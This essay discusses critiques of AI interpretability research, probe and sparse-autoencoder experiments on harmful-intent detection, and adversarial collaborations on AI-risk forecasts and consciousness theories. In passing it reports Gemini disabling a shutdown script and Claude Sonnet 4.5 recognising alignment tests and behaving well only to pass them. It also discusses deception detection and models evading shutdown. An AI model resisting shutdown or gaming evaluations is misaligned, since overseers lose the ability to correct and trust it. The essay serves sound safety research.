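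Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, described interpretability as a bet on new "affordances", meaning new things people could do with a model that could help other safety methods. In debate, for instance, two models argue against each other to help a human judge, and better tools might let each challenge the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated argument. Shah did not try to derive today's projects from such hopes, but he wanted more work on practical tasks, because researchers who don't understand a model will fail at them.

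Shah also pointed out an inconsistency. Charbel-Raphaël had complained that interpretability could help developers build more powerful systems, and that a model trained against an interpretability tool would learn to trick it, but both complaints apply to almost any method for building aligned models. Shah suspected that the real disagreement was about whether to build such models at all or to seek a very long pause in AI progress. The post supports his suspicion, since Charbel-Raphaël wanted to slow progress and "wait a couple of decades".

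Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the criticism but narrowed it. He thought mechanistic interpretability would be useful only if researchers could explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model. He estimated that a full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 200,000 pages. Existing explanations covered hand-picked parts and still lost most of the model's performance. He saw a clearer path for methods that start from a high-level question about a model rather than trying to explain it piece by piece.

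Abram Demski read the post to see whether it would persuade him not to work on interpretability, and it mostly didn't. He thought much of its argument was that existing work was unimpressive, which researchers could answer by doing better work. He still wanted everyone considering the field to read it.

A later post on the forum LessWrong answered what its author called "blanket" criticism. The author accepted that a network could in principle hide deception so well that no one could find it, but argued that training produces only certain kinds of network, which may be more orderly. Deception is also a high-level behaviour, so a tool might detect it without accounting for every neuron. The author claimed only that this was plausible enough to refute the view that interpretability can't work, not that it was likely. That is a fair answer to a claim of impossibility, but a researcher choosing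 between agendas needs to know how likely success is.

Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He preferred to keep many possible benefits in mind rather than plan backwards from one fragile chain of steps.

### When unforeseeable uses are a good defence

Ngo's objection is the most important of these replies because any team could use it to dismiss any critic. It still has merit, since a rule that every project must name its application in advance would have prevented a good deal of valuable science.

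But a project without a known application can still have results that people can check. Galileo knew of no use for Jupiter's moons, but anyone with a telescope could check whether they were there. Ngo also asked for checkable results when he recommended investigations that give useful feedback. His argument therefore supports exploratory work whose findings could be shown to be wrong, for example when researchers use their account of a model to predict how it will behave on new inputs. It gives much less support to work that yields only attractive pictures of a network.

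The argument also doesn't show how many people should work on interpretability, because unforeseeable benefits might come from other basic sciences that could use the same money, such as mathematical theories of learning or neuroscience. Ngo himself agreed that, on the figures in the post, junior researchers were probably too concentrated on interpretability.

Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability, makes a related argument from history in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He reminds discouraged colleagues that people once thought number theory, information theory and neural networks irrelevant. Such a list leaves out the fields that people rightly dismissed, so we can't tell from it how often a dismissed field turns out to matter.

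Useful applications of electricity took generations to arrive, so someone who expects dangerous AI systems within ten years has much less reason to wait for surprises than someone who expects them in fifty.

If supporters of an agenda raise Ngo's objection only after a critic has shown that their method can't do what they promised, the agenda becomes impossible to criticise. The objection then has the same fault as any route to impact that a team proposes after seeing the results. In one of 19 entries, Nanda asks whether the field needs a theory of impact at all, since understanding a black box must surely help. No result could count against that entry, so it can't replace the other 18.

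A team can avoid the problem by saying beforehand which of its work is exploratory. In its impact case, the probe team names one tool, one use and four steps, so it can't use Ngo's objection to defend a step that a critic has refuted. If the team also wants to spend a day a week following its curiosity, it can say so and judge that day by whether it learned anything it could confirm.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

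After 2023, many interpretability researchers put their hopes in sparse autoencoders. A single number inside a language model usually plays a part in many concepts, which makes activations hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. For any given text, nearly every f is zero. Researchers hoped each direction would match one concept a person could recognise, such as a city or a kind of insult.

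Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a model, so it is hard to tell whether a dictionary is right. Researchers had mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce the activations with a given number of entries. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the method on a task that anyone could score.

The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team chose it partly because they thought sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples, so it can pick up accidental features of those examples. A probe limited to a few of the autoencoder's dictionary entries should be less prone to this and cope better with unfamiliar requests.

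Smith and colleagues trained their probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from a different mix of sources. The test set included kinds of jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get past a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A probe that used one dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to lose useful information, because ordinary probes did worse when they used its reconstruction of the activations.

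The team did find one benefit of the autoencoder. Its dictionary entries helped the team notice that harmful and harmless examples in the data differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited. The team fixed the data before the comparison, so the probe in effect benefited from the autoencoder too. But the team thought it could probably have found the problem by simpler means.

Other groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at spotting poor data and misleading correlations. The researchers had "really wanted" the autoencoders to do better, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results. Each time they tried hard to find a strong simple method, the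 autoencoders' advantage disappeared.

That is a clear example of motivated reasoning, and it shows why a team should choose the rival method before seeing any results. The researchers deserve credit for looking for strong rivals even though weak ones would have given them the answer they wanted.

These experiments fit Greenblatt's comment better than Charbel-Raphaël's broader claim that people can usually do better without interpretability. The method that performed best also looked inside the model, but it was used to answer a narrower question. Nanda told the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective.

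This is somewhat encouraging for the probe team, although a user's harmful intent may be easier to detect than a model's own deception. A comparison of two kinds of probe also can't show whether either beats a monitor that reads only outputs, which is the step the team's critic will focus on.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

Smith and colleagues found their results disheartening but did not think these alone justified a change of course. They were persuaded because other groups had also reported negative results and there were few convincing successes. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find a task at which they beat other methods. The team gave this research a lower priority but did not call it useless.

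In December 2025 the team announced a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what Google DeepMind calls pragmatic interpretability. A project should now have a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. Researchers may still follow their curiosity for a limited time, but they should then show that what they learned helps with some task. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising.

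Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and said bluntly that it believed better tests would have saved it a lot of time. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the hope of deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking is probably dead.

Two investigations illustrate the new approach. In one, Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and tried different instructions. The model appeared confused about which instruction took priority, and it always complied with shutdown once the prompt said that shutdown came first. Charbel-Raphaël had expected that such cases could be resolved without examining the model's internals, and this one was.

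The other investigation is the best evidence in the field's favour. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial, but without it the tests would have made the model look safer than it was.

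In August 2025 Potts had written that he still had no clear example of a safety success. He noted that people found and fixed extreme flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o without, as far as the public knew, any help from interpretability. The Sonnet result is closer to the example he was looking for. It came from a simple technique, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) stresses that more complex methods did less well.

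Sparse autoencoders have had some success too. Google DeepMind credits them with helping researchers extract a goal that others had hidden in a model and revealing that models plan ahead. It now considers them more useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for than for finding something researchers already have in mind.

The change of direction displeased people on several sides. Ngo renewed his objection in the comment about Newton and Darwin, and worried that researchers who consider only plans that pay off within ten years will avoid the most important science. Google DeepMind had anticipated a similar objection in the announcement. It granted that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration and that part of the field should do such work, but it expected too many people to do it anyway because researchers enjoy it.

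A long-time sceptic complained that the field had taken years to reach an "entirely foreseeable" outcome. Outcomes usually look foreseeable afterwards, but this critic had left interpretability out of a list of research problems published in 2021. The omission is better evidence of foresight than the critic's memory would be, although it is not a prediction of what would go wrong.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that looking inside models takes extra effort, yet pragmatic interpretability judges the researchers who do it against rivals who don't. Yogesh expects that over time only work that improves a chosen score will survive, whether or not anyone understands models better. One example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers warn that it may describe things that are not there, so it could falsely report the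 thoughts that a monitor is looking for.

The worry is reasonable, but a score can measure understanding. In the hidden-goal experiment, researchers had to work out the model's goal, which tested whether they understood the model. The Sonnet researchers also explore freely and find objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. On that evidence, a group can pursue understanding and still test its work, as long as the test doesn't determine every step.

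### Which criticisms held up

Around the end of 2024, Charbel-Raphaël went back through his post and gave a rough probability that each claim had been right, which few critics do.

| Claim in 2023 | Probability that he was right | His comment |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor way to predict future systems | Over 90% | It still had not predicted any reliably |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | A little too strong, but the first major evidence of deception came from other methods |
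| Other methods do the same jobs better | 30–70% | He knew of no realistic task on which a mechanistic method won |
| Using interpretability for safety could be harmful, because it also helps capabilities | 10–30% | He was probably wrong |
| Useful results will be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | They probably won't add much to capabilities |

The critic gave himself several poor marks, although people who grade themselves may be lenient. In 2023 he had pointed hurried readers to the parts he was most confident about, which covered auditing for deception, listing a model's concepts and better research agendas. He was still happy with the agendas, but he was now unsure about deception and thought he might have been wrong about whether researchers could list a model's concepts.

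The critic had softened mainly because sparse autoencoders worked better than he expected. Within months, simpler methods outperformed them in experiments at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, disappointing the technique's supporters. A team shouldn't treat an objection as settled just because the person who raised it has withdrawn it.

His largest oversight was assuming in 2023 that people could find bad behaviour without interpretability, by testing models from the outside. The Sonnet case shows how that can fail, because a model that recognises a test can pass it and still behave badly elsewhere. Potts had expected behavioural tests to stop working eventually. He wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on such tests for now and invest in interpretability for when they failed.

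The Sonnet case also supports Ngo on one point. None of Nanda's 19 entries mentions stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested. The result could count as auditing, but nobody on either side in 2022 or 2023 seems to have had this use in mind.

Microscope AI has also done a little better than its critic expected. Researchers who studied the chess program AlphaZero found concepts in it that were new to skilled players and helped them play better. In his review, Charbel-Raphaël called their paper very cool, though he expects future general-purpose systems to teach people such concepts directly.

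### Whether the criticism changed anyone's course

A leading interpretability team changed direction in 2025, but most of the evidence suggests that it did so for reasons other than a critic's 2023 attack on the field.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team knew about the criticism, since Nanda had commented on it before publication. Yet in 2024 the team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. These goals suggest that the criticism had not persuaded the team to be more practical. Nanda himself favoured Ngo and Shah's side of the dispute.

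Smith and colleagues cite their own experiments and those of other groups as reasons for the later change, and the December announcement adds that rapid progress in AI had created new opportunities. Google DeepMind also thanks nine people by name for making its points earlier. Charbel-Raphaël is not one of them, but the list may be incomplete, because people forget where they first met an idea, and the team writes that there were probably many others. The list does include Greenblatt, who had replied to the 2023 post, and Stephen Casper, whose earlier criticism of the field Charbel-Raphaël had drawn on, so some of the same arguments may have reached the team through other people.

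In the announcement, the team thanks Shah most warmly and says he was "right about many of these points well before we were". In his 2023 reply, Shah was already losing interest in analyzing small algorithms by hand and asking for practical tasks that would expose a lack of understanding. The position the team adopted in 2025 is closer to that reply than to the post he was answering. As a trusted colleague who made a milder case for years, Shah probably influenced the team more than an outsider who made a sweeping case once.

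Others left mechanistic interpretability for their own reasons. *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* cites changes in AI. Companies now deploy models together with tools and other software, while interpretability researchers still mostly study single networks.

So the experiments seem to have moved the team, but we can't tell how much the criticism contributed. It may have made people readier to run the experiments or to believe the results. Charbel-Raphaël was a sincere dissenter, the kind that helped most in Nemeth's experiments, but the people he criticised still spent another year on the approach he doubted. A team could separate the two influences by recording its probabilities before and after the critic reports, as it would with a language model's objections, and again after each later experiment.

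### Commissioning a critic

The dispute suggests several ways to get more from outside criticism than the interpretability researchers did. These suggestions come from a single case, and nobody has tested them.

The team should give the critic a written case for the research's impact and mark the routes to impact it would defend. Charbel-Raphaël had to choose his targets from a quick list of other people's arguments, and he admitted that some of the ideas he attacked had no supporters. A team that struggles to write its case can take starting points from *Impact stories for model internals*, which grew out of an exercise at a 2023 workshop for AI researchers. The team should also label any exploratory part of the agenda, so that the critic doesn't waste time demanding an application for it.

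Next, the team should ask the critic for the weakest step rather than a verdict on the whole agenda. If she judges the whole agenda, the team is likely to defend all of it, and both sides can argue for years without naming a result that would settle anything. The debate over sparse autoencoders became productive when researchers asked whether one method beat another at a specific task. If the critic thinks different work would serve the goal better, she should break that alternative into steps too. Otherwise the team will compare its own plan, whose flaws have been exposed, to an alternative that nobody has examined.

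The critic should also say what she thinks of alignment research in general. Shah had to infer that Charbel-Raphaël's deeper aim was to slow AI down. A critic with that aim can still find real flaws in a detector, but the team needs to know which of her objections would remain if she thought alignment work was worthwhile.

Paying a critic can improve the criticism. Someone who posts in public has to attract readers, and Charbel-Raphaël used jokes and deliberately strong claims to do it. A paid critic already has the audience she needs, so she can simply write that a step has a 40% chance of failing. She also has time to read about failed experiments that never appeared in a paper. But she may be gentle in the hope of more work. A fixed fee helps, and a funder, rather than the team, could choose and pay her.

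Finally, the team should publish a reply that goes through her objections in order. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected their interpretability work to achieve. Shah gave him a thoughtful personal answer, but said he could not speak for Google DeepMind or even for its interpretability team. The team published a full account of its strategy more than two years later. An earlier account might not have changed the research, but outsiders would have learned from it which results the team was counting on.

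The reply should set a date for revisiting the objections. Charbel-Raphaël's review of his own claims is more informative than most of the original argument, because by then he had evidence to check them against. The probe team therefore asks its critic to assign a probability to each objection and books her for one more day in October 2027, when she and the team leader will each grade the list before seeing the other's grades.

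## Adversarial collaboration with researchers who disagree

Critics and supporters of interpretability argued for almost two years before the decisive experiments without agreeing which results would count for which side. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on this first and then run the test together.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method. An early example is the 2001 paper he wrote with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig, *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* The conjunction effect occurs when people judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether people still make this mistake when they estimate how many people fit a description rather than how likely someone is to fit it. They agreed on experiments to test this, with Mellers as arbiter, but still interpreted the results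 differently.

### The procedure

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Their advice and the practice of two large projects suggest the following procedure.

1. **Choose opponents.** They need a definite disagreement and some willingness to learn from each other. Several of the scholars thought that not everyone has the temperament for it.
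2. **Restate the other side's view.** Each side describes what the other believes until the other accepts the description. Some disputes turn out to be about words, because the two sides use one term for different things.
3. **Agree on the tests.** Before anyone collects data, the two sides write down what each of them predicts and what every possible result would mean.
4. **Appoint a neutral party.** The arbiter settles disputes about design and keeps busy people to their deadlines. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which.
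5. **Publish together.** The two sides commit to this whatever the result, and the paper can record what they still disagree about.

Most of the 29 scholars found adversarial collaboration harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to argue about methods at length before starting. But serious conflict was rare, nobody rated the work below their usual standard, and 27 would do it again, though nine of those only in the right circumstances. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these opinions come only from people who finished or nearly finished. Tetlock and Clark had also been recommending the method for years.

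Restating the other side's view can be useful without the rest of an adversarial collaboration. Boeree's *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy* describes an event at which two people with different views on regulating AI first debated, then made the best case for each other's position and attacked their own. An afternoon of this could show the probe team what its critic thinks, but it wouldn't produce a result that either side had promised to accept.

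### Twenty-two people on the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, made the largest attempt to use the method on AI risk. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, was 0.38%. The two groups worked together for months, but neither changed its view much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never seen the best arguments, or that the two groups hadn't talked enough.

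In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report a smaller project that tested this suspicion in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of the concerned participants.

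Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

For eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every fortnight. On each call, a sceptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which were questions whose answers would change their forecasts and would mostly be known by 2030. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when the tone turned combative. The sceptics also read a recommended series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

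| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but little of the movement seems to have come from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to respond. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often animal species died out after humans arrived, one gave more weight to an AI takeover that stopped short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they showed no clear shift as a group. The study had no comparison group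 that skipped the discussions, so we can't tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. More than half of each group was satisfied with the opposing group, although some participants still felt misunderstood. This is only moderate evidence, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, because a person can summarise an argument accurately without appreciating how strong it is.

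The two groups agreed on more than a reader would guess from the headline figures. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put a 30% chance on at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population, against 40% for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

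The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned group was willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future and wanted demonstrations. An impact case is an argument of this theoretical kind. If the probe team's critic thinks as these sceptics did, refining the argument won't persuade her, and the team should show her a result.

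### The arithmetic of a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising, the participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then worked out the risk if it did not happen from the averaging rule that the probe team applied to its imagined comparison with a monitor:

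P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe | crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe | no crux).

Their worked example has a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She gives the crux a 20% chance of happening, and would put the risk at 6.2% if it did and 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%.

The event would be good news and would lower her forecast by 18.8 points. But she thinks it probably won't happen, in which case her forecast will rise by 4.7 points.

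This crux is about as informative as the best one that the typical concerned participant found for herself. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each crux with an oracle who simply reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The maximum values they give match a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory,

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p).

At 25%, the participant's uncertainty, H, is 0.2442, and an oracle would reduce it to zero. Learning the answer to the crux would leave H at 0.1009 if the event happened and 0.2642 if it did not, for an expected value of 0.2315. She can therefore expect the answer to remove about 5% of her uncertainty. The typical sceptic's best crux would remove nearly 10%, but the sceptic has much less uncertainty to begin with.

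A question that would change one side's forecast may not change the other's. The concerned group's best crux that would be resolved by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nanda, Ngo and Shah, would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%, while the typical sceptic's would not change. The sceptics' best crux was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. Each group would therefore learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. That is reasonable if those people would change their minds only because of new evidence, but it doesn't identify what evidence to look for.

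The best crux for the two groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation would conclude that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The medians below come from separate answers, so they don't average out exactly as one person's numbers would.

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
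| Chance that testers reach this conclusion by the end of 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do not | 22.8% | 0.1% |

On these medians, the groups would be more than 20 points apart whatever the testers concluded. A positive finding would make the typical sceptic ten times as worried, but would narrow the gap by less than one point. Rosenberg and colleagues also compared individual sceptics with individual concerned participants, and expected the testers' conclusion to reduce the median pair's gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

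The averaging rule helps to explain why the figure is so low. Suppose the concerned participant in the example meets a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, and both give the same event a 20% chance. The sceptic would put the risk at 3.37% if the event happened and 0.41% if it did not. The gap between them would be 2.83 points in the first case and 29.29 in the second, which averages 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 = 24 points, the same as the gap now.

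When two people give an event the same probability, they cannot expect learning whether it happens to bring them closer on average. A good shared crux is one where they disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happens will bring them close together either way. The real groups disagreed about whether the testers would find dangerous capabilities, but unlike Alice and Bob, they also disagreed about what the finding would mean.

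Some of the difficulty is specific to this dispute. The period in question runs for seventy years after 2030. The sceptics also couldn't expect to change their estimates much, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The 5% applies to a single question, and nobody asked participants how they would react if several alarming things happened together, so events before 2030 could bring the groups closer than any one crux suggests. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most questions, and there may be better cruxes that nobody thought of.

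### Two theories of consciousness

Experiments can address some disputes much more directly. In the Cogitate project, supporters of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience agreed on predictions that a brain scanner could test. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, links consciousness to the broadcast of information across large parts of the brain. Its supporters give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and its supporters expect that network to lie mainly at the back.

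Planning began at a meeting in Seattle in March 2018. According to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Dehaene, Tononi and Christof Koch, another supporter of Tononi's theory, helped develop the predictions along with researchers who backed neither theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the protocol in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the main results. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. They developed their analysis on a third of the sample and ran the final tests on the rest.

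*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded each participant's brain activity with one of three methods. The two sides had agreed on three kinds of prediction, with criteria for passing and failing.

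| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person is seeing? | The prefrontal cortex must carry this information | Best at the back, and adding the prefrontal cortex should not help |
| What keeps an image in mind? | Brief bursts in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the image |
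| Which areas work in step? | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex | Areas within the back of the brain, for as long as the image lasts |

Each theory got some predictions right and some important ones wrong. The researchers could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, for about as long as the image lasted. Using electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, they could do so with about 70% accuracy for a few tenths of a second. They mostly could not tell from the prefrontal cortex which way a face was turned, although viewers plainly see this. The predicted burst of activity when an image disappeared was also generally missing. Nor did the researchers find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted.

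The neutral researchers declined to name a winner. Supporters of integrated information theory took the results as support for their claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They suggested that the missing synchrony was quite possibly due to sparse electrode coverage, since only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also complained that the final analysis had departed from the agreed way of choosing recording sites. Supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation.

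The complaint about electrodes may be correct. Twelve is very few, and a theory shouldn't be rejected because surgeons put a patient's electrodes somewhere else. But it is hard to know how much weight to give even a good explanation when it comes after a failed prediction. A similar excuse would be less convincing for workspace theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared, so the equipment could have picked up a burst when the images disappeared.

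Ferrante and colleagues had warned that supporters could respond to bad results by changing the claim about brain regions and keeping the mathematical core, which no current experiment can test directly. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a different adversarial collaboration on consciousness, describes a related danger. When every theory must predict the result of the same experiment, the parties may settle on a test that is peripheral to some of the theories and that neither side would mind losing.

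Still, the Cogitate researchers had a great advantage over the forecasters who argued about 2100, because they could run an experiment. They could show somebody a face for one second and check whether a burst of brain activity followed when it disappeared. The project took seven years, but whoever was wrong about the burst could find out before it ended. The forecasters could only exchange arguments, agree on what to watch for, and wait.

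### Whether changed minds are the right measure

On one view, an adversarial collaboration that changes nobody's mind has failed. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the aim as reaching a joint belief, and by that standard both projects did badly. The results of Isch and colleagues' survey of 29 scholars were not much better. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and the rest said it was complicated. None thought that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough.

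If scholars judged their results impartially, we would expect a few to report losing. Isch and colleagues suggest that losers may have been less likely to reply, or that few of these projects produced a clear winner. They also accept that motivated reasoning may persist even under such careful rules. Their survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Defenders of the method say that its main audience is people outside the dispute. A doctoral student choosing a field can read what each side predicted, see which predictions failed, and notice which side needed an excuse, even if neither Dehaene nor Tononi concedes anything. The written predictions also protect her from experts' faulty memories. Tetlock found in earlier work that many experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. Supporters of a theory may also commit to more tests even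 if they don't abandon it. Koch and Tononi, for example, helped write *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which describes plans for further tests in monkeys and mice.

People are also sometimes right not to change their minds. The forecasters mostly exchanged arguments, many of them familiar, and the events they had agreed to watch for were still years away. An arbiter of several collaborations told Isch and colleagues that nobody had completely changed their mind, but that the results hadn't warranted it because both sides had usually been exaggerating a little.

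The defence is mostly convincing, but if a changed mind counts as success and an unchanged one counts as clarifying the debate, no result could show that the method had failed. Someone could check the claim about onlookers by asking readers for their probabilities before and after they read the joint paper. Neither the Forecasting Research Institute nor the Cogitate team reports doing this.

A better standard is whether people change their minds by as much as they said they would. The participant who promised to move from 25% to 29.7% if an event didn't happen should explain why if the deadline passes without the event and she is still at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to make such comparisons around 2030, when most of its questions have answers. Those comparisons won't settle how much a good record on these questions should make anyone trust a forecast for 2100.

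This standard also suits a research team better than counting converts. Onlookers may be the main audience for a dispute between two famous theories, but the probe team's own members decide what it works on. If they run a joint test, lose and stay just as confident, the test has done little to improve that decision, even if outside readers learned something from the paper.

### An agreement about step three

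The probe team and its critic, the engineer who builds output monitors, agree to test only the third step of the impact case, the claim that the tool beats cheaper methods that don't look inside the model. They could argue for years about whether the team's agenda will lower the risk from AI. The details and numbers below are invented.

They begin by restating each other's views and find a difference that neither had noticed. The critic has said in public that probes add little to output monitors, which is a claim about using both together. The team claims in its third step that a probe does better than a monitor. Both claims could be false, because a probe could catch fewer lies overall but catch the ones the monitor misses. They decide to settle the test by comparing the two methods, and to also report how the combination did.

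The arbiter is a researcher who has built neither kind of detector. She collects 600 transcripts in which a current model deceives someone and 15,000 in which it is honest, and both sides approve her rules for telling them apart. Each side gets a third of the transcripts to develop its own method, so the critic can't later complain that the team compared its tool with a weak monitor. The arbiter keeps the rest sealed.

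For the final test, she sets each detector so that it wrongly flags 100 of the 10,000 remaining honest transcripts, or 1%. The probe wins if it catches at least 40 more of the 400 remaining deceptive transcripts than the monitor does. If the two methods make independent mistakes, luck would typically produce a difference of no more than about 14. A smaller lead than 40 doesn't count as a win, because the monitor is easier to develop.

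Before the arbiter opens the sealed transcripts, each side writes down four numbers.

| | Probe team | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Present probability that step three is true | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the probe wins this test | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Probability of step three if the probe wins | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Probability of step three if it does not | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The team's numbers are the ones it gave when it first imagined this comparison. The critic's numbers also obey the averaging rule, since 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1. If either column had broken the rule, the arbiter would have sent it back. Neither side would come close to certainty, because step three is about models far more capable than the one in the test.

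The two sides' probabilities are now 0.30 apart. If the probe doesn't win, the gap will shrink to 0.15. If it wins, both sides will raise their probabilities by 0.20 and the gap will stay at 0.30, so anyone who judged the collaboration only by the gap would wrongly conclude that they had learned nothing from the test. On average, the gap would shrink by 25% if the team is right about the probe's chances of winning, and by 40% if the critic is. Both figures are larger than the 5% in the forecasting project, partly because the numbers here are invented, but also because the test bears directly on the disputed claim.

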